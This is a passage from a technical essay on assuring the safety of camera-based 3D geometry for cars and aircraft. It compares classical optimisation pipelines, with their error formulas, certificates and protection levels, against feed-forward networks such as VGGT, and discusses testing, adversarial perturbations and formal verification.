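Residuals can reveal a wrong measurement only if there are more measurements than unknowns. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) calculates an aircraft's pose from an image of runway corners whose real-world coordinates are known. Three corners give six image coordinates for six unknowns, so some pose will generally fit them perfectly even if one corner is wrong. A fourth corner adds two spare measurements. The software divides each residual by its expected standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. With Gaussian noise and no wrong corners, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds 9.2 in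 1% of images. A larger sum suggests that at least one corner is wrong.

VGGT has no residuals of this kind. Its depth map and pointmap can be inconsistent, but the same network produces both, and neither is a measurement. To get real residuals, an engineer would have to match features with separate software, which brings back part of the optimisation pipeline.

### Covariance and its assumptions

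Small residuals don't guarantee a small error. Moving a distant point 10 m further away may shift its image by a tenth of a pixel, so the residuals would hardly change. The covariance accounts for this. It comes from the curvature of the objective, which is how steeply the sum of squared errors rises as the estimate moves away from the best fit. If it rises steeply, the measurements leave little room for other answers. Bruvik and colleagues calculate the covariance of the pose as

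$$\Sigma_{\text{pose}} = \left(H^\top\, \Sigma_{\text{meas}}^{-1}\, H\right)^{-1}$$

The matrix $\Sigma_{\text{meas}}$ contains the variances of the measurement noise. $H$ contains the derivatives of the projection, so each entry is how many pixels a measurement would shift per unit change in one unknown. The expression in brackets approximates the curvature, and the diagonal of its inverse gives the variance of each unknown.

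The formula holds only if several things are true:

- The noise is Gaussian, averages zero and is as large as $\Sigma_{\text{meas}}$ states.
- Errors in different keypoints are independent.
- The projection is nearly linear over the range of the likely errors.
- All the matches are correct.

### How far off is a stereo camera at 22 metres?

For a pair of parallel cameras, the calculation fits on one line. Li and Waslander (2019), in *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization*, use the standard model, in which a point at depth $Z$ appears at horizontal positions that differ between the two images by the disparity $d = fB/Z$. Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the baseline, the distance between the cameras. Solving for $Z$ and differentiating gives

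$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}, \qquad \left|\frac{\partial Z}{\partial d}\right| = \frac{fB}{d^2} = \frac{Z^2}{fB}, \qquad \sigma_Z \approx \frac{Z^2\,\sigma_d}{fB}$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the matching error and $\sigma_Z$ that of the depth.

Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a baseline of 30 cm and a matching error of half a pixel. At 22 m the disparity is 13.6 pixels, and

$$\sigma_Z \approx \frac{22^2 \times 0.5}{1000 \times 0.3} \approx 0.8\ \text{m}$$

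At 24 m, the car's requirement allows an overestimate of at most 1 m, and the standard deviation is already 0.96 m. If the errors are Gaussian, the estimate from a single matched point would exceed the limit about 15% of the time.

For an overestimate of 1 m to occur only once in a million measurements, 1 m must equal 4.75 standard deviations, so $\sigma_Z$ must be 0.21 m. According to the formula, the engineer could achieve this by placing the cameras 1.4 m apart or by finding a matcher that is accurate to 0.11 pixels. She could also average many points on the obstacle, but this helps much less if their errors have a common cause.

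The one-in-a-million figure can't be taken literally, because errors that rare mostly come from false matches, which the Gaussian model leaves out. The formula also assumes that $f$ and $B$ are exact, but a baseline entered 1% too large makes every distance 1% too long. Even so, the formula shows before any test drive that one matched point from this pair of cameras isn't good enough.

### Why there is no such formula for a feed-forward 3D model

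VGGT never computes a disparity with a known matching error, and it estimates the camera positions itself instead of taking the baseline as an input. An engineer therefore has no value to enter for $\sigma_d$ or $B$.

An engineer could differentiate the network with respect to its input pixels to estimate how much camera noise changes the depth. However, the derivatives would not reveal errors that the network learned in training. If it places all low trailers 3 m too far away, its depth estimate might barely react to noise and still be 3 m off.

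The stereo formula also shows when stereo stops working, because $\sigma_Z$ grows without limit as the baseline shrinks to zero. VGGT still outputs a depth for every pixel when given a single image. Wang and colleagues show it reconstructing a scene from two images that don't overlap, which leaves nothing to triangulate. In such cases the depth has to come from what the network learned about typical scenes. Bratulić and colleagues covered small parts of an object with white patches in one of two images, and about half of the attention heads that had matched those parts before still pointed to the right place. The network had filled in matches that were no longer visible, and no figure for matching error applies to those.

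An engineer can plot VGGT's error against distance on a test set and fit a curve, but can't tell from the curve how the error would change if the distance between the cameras doubled. With the stereo formula, the engineer can calculate that the error would halve.

### Detecting when the images cannot give an answer

Researchers call the geometry degenerate when the measurements don't determine the answer. In this case, the matrix in brackets in the covariance formula has an eigenvalue of zero and can't be inverted. The matching eigenvector shows which change to the estimate would leave the images the same, such as a change of scale for a single moving camera.

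Eigenvalues close to zero are more common in practice. For example, when a robot drives down a corridor with plain walls, the only visible features are the long edges where the walls meet the floor. These edges determine the robot's sideways position but look the same after it has moved a metre forward. The eigenvalue for forward motion is therefore almost zero, so the software can detect this and rely on the wheel sensors for that direction.

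Stary and colleagues consider the ability to solve underdetermined problems an advantage of feed-forward models. For the robot in the corridor, this ability could be a hazard, because the network outputs a forward motion that looks like any other and its computation has no eigenvalue that an engineer could check.

### From assumptions to requirements

Each stage of the pipeline depends on an assumption that an engineer can write down and turn into a requirement. The limits in this table are only examples for the stereo car.

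| Stage | Assumption | What to check | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The focal length and baseline are as measured | Residuals that grow towards the image edges | Baseline known to within 3 mm |
| Matching | Correct matches are accurate to about half a pixel | Spread of the residuals | Raise an alarm if the typical residual exceeds 1 pixel |
| RANSAC | The largest group of consistent matches belongs to the static scene | Number and share of inliers | Reject a pose with fewer than 50 inliers |
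| Triangulation | The rays meet at a wide enough angle | Predicted $\sigma_Z$ of each point | Don't use single points with $\sigma_Z$ above 0.21 m for braking |
| Bundle adjustment | The optimiser has found the best solution | A certificate of optimality, if one is available | Reject a map without a certificate |

An assessor can challenge any row separately. For example, she might ask how the manufacturer knows that the baseline stays within 3 mm when the windscreen heats up in summer, and an engineer can measure that.

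### Proving that a solution is the best one

The assumption in the last row of the table is often hard to check. Because an optimiser only takes small steps, it can stop at a local minimum, where every small change makes the fit worse but a very different solution would be better. *SE-Sync* (Rosen, Carlone and colleagues, 2016) points out that this can happen even when the measurements contain fairly little noise. Ordinary solvers also cannot confirm that they have found the best solution.

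SE-Sync can do this for a problem called pose-graph optimisation. A robot has measured its motion between many pairs of positions, each measurement is slightly wrong, and the software searches for the set of poses that best fits them all. This is difficult because the set of valid rotations is curved, which creates local minima. SE-Sync allows a larger set of matrices that includes all valid rotations and many invalid ones. This relaxed problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

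Since the relaxed problem permits more solutions, its lowest cost can't be higher than that of the original problem. This gives

$$p_{\text{relaxed}} \;\le\; p_{\text{best}} \;\le\; p_{\text{found}}$$

where $p_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest possible cost for valid poses and $p_{\text{found}}$ is the cost of the poses that the software returns. If $p_{\text{relaxed}}$ and $p_{\text{found}}$ are both 100, no other set of poses fits better. If they are 100 and 130, the poses may still be optimal, but nobody has proved it.

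This certificate of optimality doesn't depend on any assumption about the noise. But the best-fitting poses are the most probable ones only if translation errors are Gaussian and rotation errors follow the Langevin distribution, a bell-shaped distribution for rotations. This noise model doesn't account for false measurements. Rosen and colleagues also prove that the relaxation gives the exact solution whenever the noise stays below some threshold, which they don't calculate. In their experiments, it still worked with up to ten times the noise typical in robotics.

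*TEASER* (Yang, Shi and Carlone, 2020) presents TEASER++, software that aligns two sets of 3D points, such as two scans of a room, and handles false matches between them. It puts a fixed limit on how much any single match can add to the objective it minimises. The software solves for scale, rotation and translation in turn, and a separate step calculates how far the rotation's objective value could be from the optimum. In 100 random trials at each of several rates of false matches, this step confirmed every correct rotation and rejected every incorrect one.

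Yang and colleagues also prove how close the result is to the truth, which is a much stronger claim than optimality. Carlone (2022), in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, calls the conditions for such a proof an "estimation contract". The contracts for TEASER depend on how bad the data can be:

- If the correct matches are free of noise and the false ones are random, three correct matches that don't lie on a line are enough to recover the exact alignment.
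- If an adversary may choose the false matches, the correct ones must outnumber them by at least three.
- If the correct matches are off by up to $\beta$, at least four of them must not lie in one plane. They must also belong to the largest group of consistent matches, and the next largest group must be clearly smaller. The translation error is then at most $(9 + 3\sqrt{3})\,\beta$, or about 14 times $\beta$.

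All three also require a valid certificate for the rotation, and the first two require the accepted matches to fit perfectly. With $\beta$ at 5 cm, the value Yang and colleagues used for indoor scans, the translation error is guaranteed only to be within 71 cm, though actual errors are usually much smaller. The bound on the rotation error includes a measure of degeneracy, so it gets weaker as the points come closer to lying in a plane.

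Certification is also slow. TEASER++ can align two scans in milliseconds, but computing the certificate took more than 200 seconds on average for the indoor scans. That may be acceptable for checking a map overnight, but it is too slow for deciding when a car should brake.

### Protection levels

Aviation has a guarantee that works in real time. A satellite receiver in an aircraft must detect faulty satellite signals and bound the position error that undetected faults can cause. The standard method is receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which Bruvik and colleagues have adapted to cameras.

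For each estimate, the system calculates a protection level, which is a bound on the error that holds with a specified probability even if a fault goes undetected. It compares this with the alert limit, the largest error that is safe. In the car, the alert limit for distance would be 1 m. If the protection level is 0.7 m, the car may use the estimate. If it is 1.4 m, the system reports that it is unavailable and the car has to rely on something else.

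Undetected faults are a problem because some errors, such as a false match on the correct epipolar line, leave no residual. In the stereo example, a match that is 1.6 pixels off along this line is enough to move the obstacle from 22 m to 25 m. If such faults can have any size and affect any measurement, the protection level is infinite. RAIM therefore works with a fixed list of fault hypotheses $H_S$, such as "corner 3 is wrong", each with a probability. The protection level is the smallest $\ell$ for which

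$$\sum_S P(H_S)\; P\big(\text{error} > \ell \ \text{ and no alarm} \mid H_S\big) \;\le\; I_{\text{req}} - P_{\text{unmonitored}}$$

$I_{\text{req}}$ is the integrity risk, the acceptable probability of a dangerous error without an alarm. $P_{\text{unmonitored}}$ is the part of that risk that engineers set aside for rare combinations of faults that aren't on the list. The guarantee holds if the list includes every other combination, the probabilities are right, the ordinary noise is Gaussian with the stated variance, and the linear approximation is good enough.

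These assumptions are harder to justify for cameras than for satellites. Two satellites rarely fail together, but Li and Waslander note that more than 10% of visual matches are often wrong. Their method for drones removes matches that disagree with the rest, then assumes that at most one faulty feature remains. On recorded drone flights, the resulting bounds were much more reliable than the usual three-standard-deviation bounds. *SLAM-based Integrity Monitoring Using GPS and Fish-eye Camera* (2019) describes a version for road vehicles that allows for several simultaneous faults in both sensors. In a test drive through a semi-urban area, adding the camera gave tighter protection levels than GPS alone.

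### When classical systems fail without warning

This evidence does not make the optimisation pipeline safe. Yang and colleagues write that RANSAC may fail "without notice", and their own certified method, TEASER++, can also fail this way. When they aligned scans of a hotel shower, TEASER++ found 57 matches that agreed with each other, but the alignment was wrong by 180°. Only three matches supported the correct alignment. In other scenes, some alignments with a valid certificate were wrong by about 90° or 180° because the scene was symmetric. The certificates were correct, since these rotations did fit the matches best, but the matches were misleading.

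Moving objects can have the same effect. Suppose a car is waiting at a traffic light, and a lorry beside it, which fills most of the image, pulls forward. The largest group of consistent matches is now on the lorry, so RANSAC estimates that the car is rolling backwards, with a high inlier count and small residuals. Carlone explains that once false matches are in the majority and agree with each other, the estimate can be arbitrarily far from the truth. He suggests returning a short list of estimates, at least one of which should be close to the truth. Another source of information, such as a wheel sensor, is then needed to choose between them.

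A feature detector may find no features on a plain white trailer. The map then has a hole where the trailer is, while the residuals elsewhere look fine. If the planning software treats the hole as free space, the car will drive into the trailer. VGGT would at least output a depth there.

The covariance is also least reliable when matches are false. Its formula contains no residuals, so a false match counts as additional information and makes the calculated uncertainty *smaller*. Some software scales the result up when the residuals are large, but this doesn't help with the lorry, whose residuals are small.

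### What is left of the difference

An optimisation pipeline can include a neural network and still yield a protection level. Bruvik and colleagues use a network to find the runway corners and make no assumptions about its architecture. They can calculate a protection level because an explicit equation relates the corners to the pose, and because there are more measurements than unknowns. If a network output the pose directly, there would be no $H$ and no residuals, so this calculation would be impossible.

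A network can be right more often than a pipeline and still give an assessor less to examine. Bratulić and colleagues arranged identical objects in a circle and lit them from one side. Classical pipelines struggled to match the objects, while VGGT did comparatively well, apparently by using the shadows. When the lighting was symmetric too, every method failed.

The pipeline offers a conditional guarantee, and people can measure many of the conditions. A manufacturer can count how often more than one faulty feature survives the checks, or how often a lorry fills most of the image. If either happens too often, the guarantee doesn't apply, but the engineers know which condition failed and can add a sensor that covers it. For VGGT, the corresponding condition would be something like "the scene is similar enough to the training data", and nobody has defined "similar enough" in a way that would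 guarantee an error below 1 m.

The pipeline's evidence was never enough on its own to show an error rate of one in a million, because testing still had to establish how often its assumptions fail on real roads. But it reduced what testing had to cover. The formula covers the stereo cameras' ordinary error, so testing can concentrate on false matches and calibration. With VGGT, testing has to establish the error of the whole network directly, for every kind of scene in the operational design domain.

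## Can testing or formal proof take the place of understanding?

A manufacturer might argue that nobody needs to understand a network that almost never fails. To support this with test driving alone, the manufacturer would have to show that failures are at least as rare as the safety case requires. The braking example allowed one collision in ten million hours, or $10^{-7}$ per hour.

### How long would the test drive take?

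If failures occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, a car gets through $T$ hours without one with probability $e^{-\lambda T}$. For 95% confidence, $T$ must be so long that a car with exactly the maximum rate would pass only 5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{10^{-7}} = 3\times 10^{7}\ \text{hours}$$

At 50 km/h, 30 million hours of driving is 1.5 billion km. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years to cover that distance, and a single collision along the way would raise the total to 47 million hours. Even a car twice as safe as required has only a 22% chance of passing the test by driving 30 million hours without a collision.

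Butler and Finelli made this argument for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), and Kalra and Paddock applied it to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 about 12.5 years at 25 mph around the clock. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths.

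Werling and colleagues call this the "Approval Trap". A company builds the car first, treats it as a black box, and then finds that it can't drive the car far enough to prove it safe.

### Shortcuts, and what they assume

Most hours of driving include no obstacle that requires braking, so engineers can skip them and test only encounters with such obstacles. Showing that a model meets the target of one violation per million encounters then requires three million encounters without a violation, each with an accurate reference distance. On a test track with one encounter every two minutes, this takes 100,000 hours instead of 30 million.

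Scenario-based testing selects the encounters systematically. As Hodge and colleagues describe it, engineers begin with a situation in words, give each parameter a range and a distribution, and then choose concrete values. Ten parameters with ten values each have 10 billion combinations. A simulator running 1,000 per second would need about four months to test them all, and with twelve parameters it would need 32 years. Random sampling avoids running every combination, but Hodge and colleagues object that it works poorly with many parameters and doesn't target rare cases, such as an obstacle that is hazardous only when other obstacles stand in particular places.

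Their own tool uses a language model to propose scenarios, runs them in simulation, and uses the results to guide its search. They report that it finds more edge cases than the methods they compared it with. But because this kind of search targets failures, an assessor can't tell from the number it finds how often they happen on the road.

Importance sampling can give a rate. Engineers test the dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards:

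$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is how often encounter $x_i$ occurs on the road, $q(x_i)$ is how often it occurs in the test, and $F(x_i)$ is 1 if the network breaks the 1 m limit and 0 otherwise. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 happens in low sun on a wet road, and the network breaks the limit in one in 1,000 of those and never anywhere else. The overall failure rate is then one in a million. Engineers who test only in low sun on wet roads will see a failure about once in 1,000 tests, and weighting each failure by 1/1,000 gives an estimate of one in a million.

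This works because the testers knew which conditions to test. If the network also misjudges low trailers in dry weather, the test will miss those failures because it includes no such cases. The estimate will stay at one in a million however high the true rate is, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the mistake.

Simulation makes each test encounter easy to run, but it can reveal a failure only if the simulator reproduces the cause. Even the simulator's reference distances can be wrong. Wang and colleagues excluded Kubric and PointOdyssey, two synthetic datasets used to train VGGT, from VGGT-Ω's training data because their artificial backgrounds give invalid depth.

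Another way to save driving is to use knowledge of how the system is built. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors missed the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Allowing for the small sample, the calculation uses failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and the probability that at least two sensors fail together is

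$$p = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1\times 10^{-5}$$

Testing the whole car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same figure, so the calculation cuts the data needed by a factor of 100. But it assumes that the sensors fail independently. If dense fog makes two of them fail together in one encounter out of 10,000, the true failure rate is about ten times the predicted one. Butler and Finelli had raised the same objection to running several separately written programs side by side. At such low rates, no experiment can confirm that the programs fail independently.

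Engineers can use an optimisation pipeline's list of assumptions to decide where to look for failures. VGGT comes with no such list, so they have to compile one from experience and can't tell when it is complete.

### Clustered failures and retrained networks

The figure of three million encounters also assumes that each one is a fresh test. In practice, a hundred encounters on the same road on the same evening share the same sun, haze and dirty windscreen. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this. If encounters come in groups of $m$, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ encounters are worth only

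$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, three million encounters count as about 275,000, and the test would need 33 million. Nobody knows the right value of $\rho$ for a feed-forward 3D model, but there are reasons to expect clustering. Every car in the fleet runs the same parameters, so a condition that misleads one car is likely to mislead the others. Conformal prediction, which turns errors on recorded data into error bounds for new data, has the same difficulty.

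Retraining is a further problem. VGGT-Ω appeared about a year after VGGT, so a test of three and a half years would outlast several generations of the model. The manufacturer could try to count some of the old version's test results towards the new one. Suppose the old version completed two million encounters without a violation. If those encounters count in full, the new version needs one million more, but if they count for half, it needs two million. An engineer would have to justify that fraction by showing how much of the old behaviour survived retraining, which is hard without knowing how the network works.

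### What tests of feed-forward models have found

Nobody has published a test of these models over millions of encounters. The available tests are much smaller, but they show which conditions make the models perform worse and how suddenly performance drops.

In *When Wider Views Fail*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave three networks ten aerial images of a building in Toronto, rendered with Google Earth Studio. The camera moved along an arc around the building, and the researchers lengthened the arc while keeping the number of images at ten. The score combines how much of the predicted surface is right with how much of the building the network recovered. A point counts as right if its distance from the reference is no more than 1% of the building's overall size.

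| Arc around the building | VGGT | Pi3X (an extension of π³) | VGGT-Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| 90° | 66% | 53% | 85% |
| 135° | 58% | 14% | 84% |
| 180° | 10% | 15% | 82% |
| 360° | 24% | 15% | 86% |

When the total angle spanned by the images increased from 135° to 180°, the angle between neighbouring images grew only from about 15° to about 20°, yet VGGT's score dropped from 58% to 10%. The network failed to match the images as views of one building and placed several copies of it in the scene. Parts of the façade still looked right, so a check of local surface quality could have missed the failure.

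The angle at which this drop occurs also depends on the scene. At 135°, Pi3X scored 14% on the Toronto building but 69% on the Transamerica Pyramid in San Francisco. An engineer therefore can't take a safe limit from one scene and write it into the operational design domain.

VGGT-Ω passed this test without a collapse, but Li and colleagues made the reference geometry by running VGGT-Ω itself on 70 images. Its scores therefore measure how closely its ten-image output matches its 70-image output, and they miss any error that appears in both. The duplicated buildings from VGGT and Pi3X would look wrong against any reference. Even with its own output as the reference, VGGT-Ω didn't outscore VGGT on every measure. At 45° in Toronto, 92% of its predicted surface counted as correct, compared with 94% for VGGT. An overall score can hide a small regression like this.

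Moving objects are another weak point. Wang and colleagues tested camera poses on Sintel, a set of clips from an animated film, using a 0-to-100 score that covers errors up to 3°. VGGT scored 15.0 and the largest VGGT-Ω scored 40.0. The average depth error was 18.9% for VGGT and 8.1% for VGGT-Ω. The braking example allows an overestimate of only 4.2% at 24 m.

Results also vary widely between datasets that seem similar. VGGT's pose score was 81.7 on NRGBD and 10.9 on 7 Scenes, although both consist of static indoor scenes. Less precise reference poses in 7 Scenes may explain part of this gap, but if they do, the benchmark can't show whether the model is accurate enough.

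None of the six datasets in that comparison was recorded from a car. VGGT-Ω's training data includes driving recordings from Waymo, but its published scores don't measure its error on roads. VGGT's depth error on KITTI is still the most relevant figure.

*Geometry-Aware Representation Denoising for Robust Multi-view 3D Reconstruction* (2026) tested a feed-forward model on five benchmarks with severe motion blur and found that its pose estimates became substantially worse. The paper attributes this to training and testing on mostly clean images. VGGT-Ω's labelled videos have a similar bias, because Wang and colleagues used a vision-language model to reject half of the candidate clips as too difficult, for reasons such as extreme motion blur. However, they added artificial blur in one training stage.

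Most such tests add the disturbance by computer. *RealX3D* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) instead recorded 55 real scenes with smoke, low light, blur, reflections or moving obstructions. It measured every scene with a laser scanner and, where possible, moved the camera along a rail twice, so that each degraded image has a clean partner from the same position. It found substantial robustness gaps among both optimisation-based and feed-forward methods. Because the laser scan provides distances in metres, the design is close to what an assessor would want. But smoke is only a rough substitute for fog, and the benchmark has no rain or snow.

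Lighting seems to matter less, at least when it is the same in both images. Bratulić and colleagues found that moderately darker, brighter or coloured light left VGGT's performance practically unchanged, while a learned matcher combined with RANSAC was more sensitive. VGGT failed more often when only one of the two images had extreme colours or light from directly above, which removes shadows, but it did well when both had the same unusual lighting. For a car, the triggering conditions to test would therefore be sudden lighting changes between images, such as at a tunnel exit, as well as darkness.

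### Long image sequences

VGGT also gets worse on sequences of more than a few hundred frames. *Analyzing the Mechanism of Attention Collapse in VGGT from a Dynamics Perspective* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the attention layers that connect all the images. In the deeper layers, different tokens begin to use nearly the same attention weights. In the extreme case, the matrix of attention weights would have rank one, so every token would receive the same weighted average and the network could no longer tell a near surface from a far one.

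The test used 500-frame indoor videos and FastVGGT, a variant of VGGT that merges similar tokens to save time. Variety was measured by the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in the attention weights. It rose from 90 with light merging to 228 with the heaviest. As merging increased and left the network fewer tokens to compare, the errors in the camera path fell and the run time dropped to 12% of the original.

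The mathematical explanation is weaker than this observation. It treats the layers as a diffusion process in which all tokens drift towards a single point, and it arrives at the bound

$$\operatorname{rank}\!\left(A^{(\ell)}\right) \le r + C\,e^{-\alpha \ell / N}$$

for the attention matrix $A^{(\ell)}$ in layer $\ell$, with $N$ tokens and constants $r$, $C$ and $\alpha$. Taken at face value, a larger $N$ makes the last term shrink more *slowly*, so longer sequences should collapse less, which is the opposite of what the formula is meant to explain. The derivation also leaves out the connections that add each layer's input back to its output, and earlier research found that these help to prevent collapse. The measured ranks of 90 to 228 are also far from one, although they are small for a sequence with hundreds of thousands of tokens.

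An engineer can use the finding without accepting the theory. Sequence length is a triggering condition that a line of ordinary code can exclude, by capping the input at the number of images the network handled reliably in testing. Most other triggering conditions, such as a reflection on a wet road, are much harder to exclude.

### Deliberately altered images

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, designed to cause a large error. Two studies from 2026 tested such changes on feed-forward models.

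Song, Luo and colleagues attacked VGGT in *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026). The attacker had full access to the model's parameters while preparing the attack, but could then apply it to new scenes within half a second. The altered images typically differed from the originals by about 8 brightness levels out of 255 (a similarity of 29.8 dB). With eight images of an object, the distance between the point clouds reconstructed before and after the attack was 2.011. In VGGT's units, the average point is about 1 away from the first camera, so this error is comparable to the size of the scene. The depth maps and camera poses also got much worse.

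*AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on feed-forward Gaussian splatting, in which a network represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that software can render from new viewpoints. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. In the main experiments, the attacker saw only the model's inputs and outputs but could query it many thousands of times. On videos of homes, a standard measure of visible error in the rendered views rose by 107% to 233%, depending on the model and the attack. The study measured how the rendered images looked, so the error in metres is unknown.

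The attacks show that very similar inputs can produce very different outputs. This undermines a common assumption in testing, that a model which passes on one image will also pass on images that look almost the same. If a network gets an obstacle right at 24 m and at 26 m, an engineer cannot assume that it is also right at 25 m.

These attacks don't show how often such errors happen by accident, because camera noise isn't chosen to do the most damage. Song and colleagues also tried random noise, which shifted the points by 0.671 in the same test. They call this negligible, though a third of the attack's effect seems too large to dismiss. The result does confirm that a deliberate search finds much worse errors than random noise does. Neither study attacked an optimisation pipeline for comparison, so they can't establish that feed-forward models are more fragile.

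The practical threat is also limited. The attacks in both studies changed digital image files, so an attacker would need access to the data between the camera and the network. Qiao and colleagues found that a perturbation designed for one model has little effect on another. A manufacturer that keeps its model's parameters secret is therefore safer, though not against someone who can buy the car and query the model.

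### What formal verification proves

Testing checks one image at a time, whereas formal verification tries to prove a statement about infinitely many, such as "for every image in this set, the reported distance is at most 23 m". The set usually contains all images whose pixel values differ from those of a given image by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$.

A tiny network shows how this works. It takes two brightness values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes a distance in metres:

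$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 18 + 4h_1 + 4h_2$$

For $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$ the network outputs 22 m, which is correct. The requirement allows an overestimate of 1 m, so $y$ must not exceed 23 m. Does this hold if both inputs can be off by up to 0.1?

Bound propagation starts from the input ranges and computes the range of every later quantity. Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so $h_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.2. The resulting upper bound on the output is $18 + 4.8 + 0.8 = 23.6$ m, so the proof fails.

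The network actually meets the requirement. The bound is too high because it combines the largest $h_1$, which needs $x_2 = 0.6$, with the largest $h_2$, which needs $x_2 = 0.4$. A verifier can fix this by treating two cases separately:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the formula simplifies to $y = 18 + 8x_1$, which is at most 22.8 m.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = 18 + 4(x_1 + x_2)$, which is below 22.8 m.

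This proves the requirement for every possible pair of values in the range, which no number of tests could do.

The difficulty is the number of cases, which doubles with each unit that could be either zero or positive, so 100 undecided units give up to about $10^{30}$ cases. Verification tools avoid most of these by using sloping lines as bounds instead of fixed ranges, and they split a case only when the bounds are too loose. The looseness still builds up from layer to layer, and VGGT has 48 alternating attention layers. Attention is also harder to bound than the units in this example because it multiplies uncertain quantities together.

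### How far are the tools from VGGT?

Researchers compare their verification tools each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The 2022 edition included VGG-16, an older image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the tasks allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers in the 2023 edition are closer to VGGT because they use attention, but they had fewer than 100,000 parameters. Although the tools keep improving, VGGT has about 1.2 billion, more than 12,000 times as many as those transformers.

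A manufacturer could use a smaller network, but even the smallest VGGT-Ω, with 200 million parameters, is some 2,000 times the size of those transformers. Smaller networks are easier to verify but likely to be less accurate, since Wang and colleagues found that errors fell steadily as they enlarged the model from 500 million to 10 billion parameters.

Even a successful proof for VGGT would cover only one photograph and images that differ from it by a few brightness levels. When the car moves forward 10 cm, edges shift across the image and many pixels change by far more than that, so the next photograph needs a new proof.

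### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee but works for networks of any size, because it needs only their outputs. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and reports the median distance. Chiang and colleagues introduced this median-based version for numerical outputs in *Detection as Regression* (2020).

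Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $q_p(x)$ the distance that a fraction $p$ of the noisy copies of image $x$ don't exceed. Someone now changes the image by $\delta$, whose length $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The new median satisfies

$$q_{\Phi(-\|\delta\|/\sigma)}(x) \;\le\; \operatorname{median}(x+\delta) \;\le\; q_{\Phi(\|\delta\|/\sigma)}(x)$$

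where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a change of length $\sigma$, the limits are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If 84% of the noisy copies give a distance of 22.9 m or less, no change of this length can raise the median above 22.9 m. Since the software can only estimate these percentiles from samples, the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

Such a change is small for a whole image. An image of 336 by 518 pixels has 522,144 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing each value by one brightness level out of 255 gives a total length of 2.8. With strong noise of $\sigma = 0.25$, that is more than 11 standard deviations, and the upper limit becomes a percentile so extreme that no realistic number of samples could estimate it. A change of length 0.25 is only enough to shift less than 1% of the values by one level.

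Stronger noise would extend the guarantee, but it would also hide the obstacle. Processing 1,000 noisy copies one after another would also take more than three minutes, even if each pass through the network took only 0.2 seconds.

### No specification for correct geometry

Faster tools would not solve the more basic problem of specifying what to prove. The requirement that matters is "whenever an obstacle is 22 m away, the reported distance is at most 23 m". To check this for a network, a verifier needs a pixel-level description of all images that show an obstacle 22 m away. Nobody can write one that covers every obstacle, road and kind of weather.

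For a single moving camera, a specification can't define the correct distance to an obstacle from the images alone, because they don't fix the scale. The same pixels can show an obstacle 22 m away or one 22 cm away in a tabletop model. To rule out the tabletop model, any specification has to include an assumption about where the car will drive.

Verification and smoothing avoid this by proving that the output is stable. But a network that outputs 22 m for every image can also be proven stable, even though it would be wrong about a pedestrian 5 m ahead. Stability only helps if the original answer was right, and checking that requires testing it against a measured distance.

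An alternative is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. Engineers could write a program that draws an obstacle at a chosen distance, in a chosen position and light, and then try to prove that the network is accurate for all of these choices. The correct distance is known because the program sets it. The proof would have to cover the drawing program as well as the network, and it would apply only to scenes the program can draw. If the program leaves out reflections on wet roads, for example, the proof would not show that the network is accurate when they are present.

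Engineers can also specify how the outputs must fit together. For instance, a point calculated from one image's depth map should land on the same surface in the next image. A program can check this for VGGT without knowing the true geometry. Such a check would catch many errors, including the duplicated buildings in Toronto. But if the network overestimates every distance and camera movement by 14%, its outputs still agree with each other and pass the check, even though an obstacle at 22 m appears at 25 m.

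## What is known about how these networks compute geometry?

Testing and formal verification compare a network's inputs with its outputs. Since 2025, several research groups have instead examined the activations of DUSt3R, VGGT and their successors, the numbers these networks compute between the input images and the result, to look for the steps of an optimisation pipeline. If a network finds matching points and derives the relative pose from them, engineers can expect it to have trouble where stereo does, such as on blank walls and repeated windows. If it relies mostly on what similar scenes looked like in training, the danger is in places that look unfamiliar. The evidence so far suggests that these networks do both.

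### How a probe works

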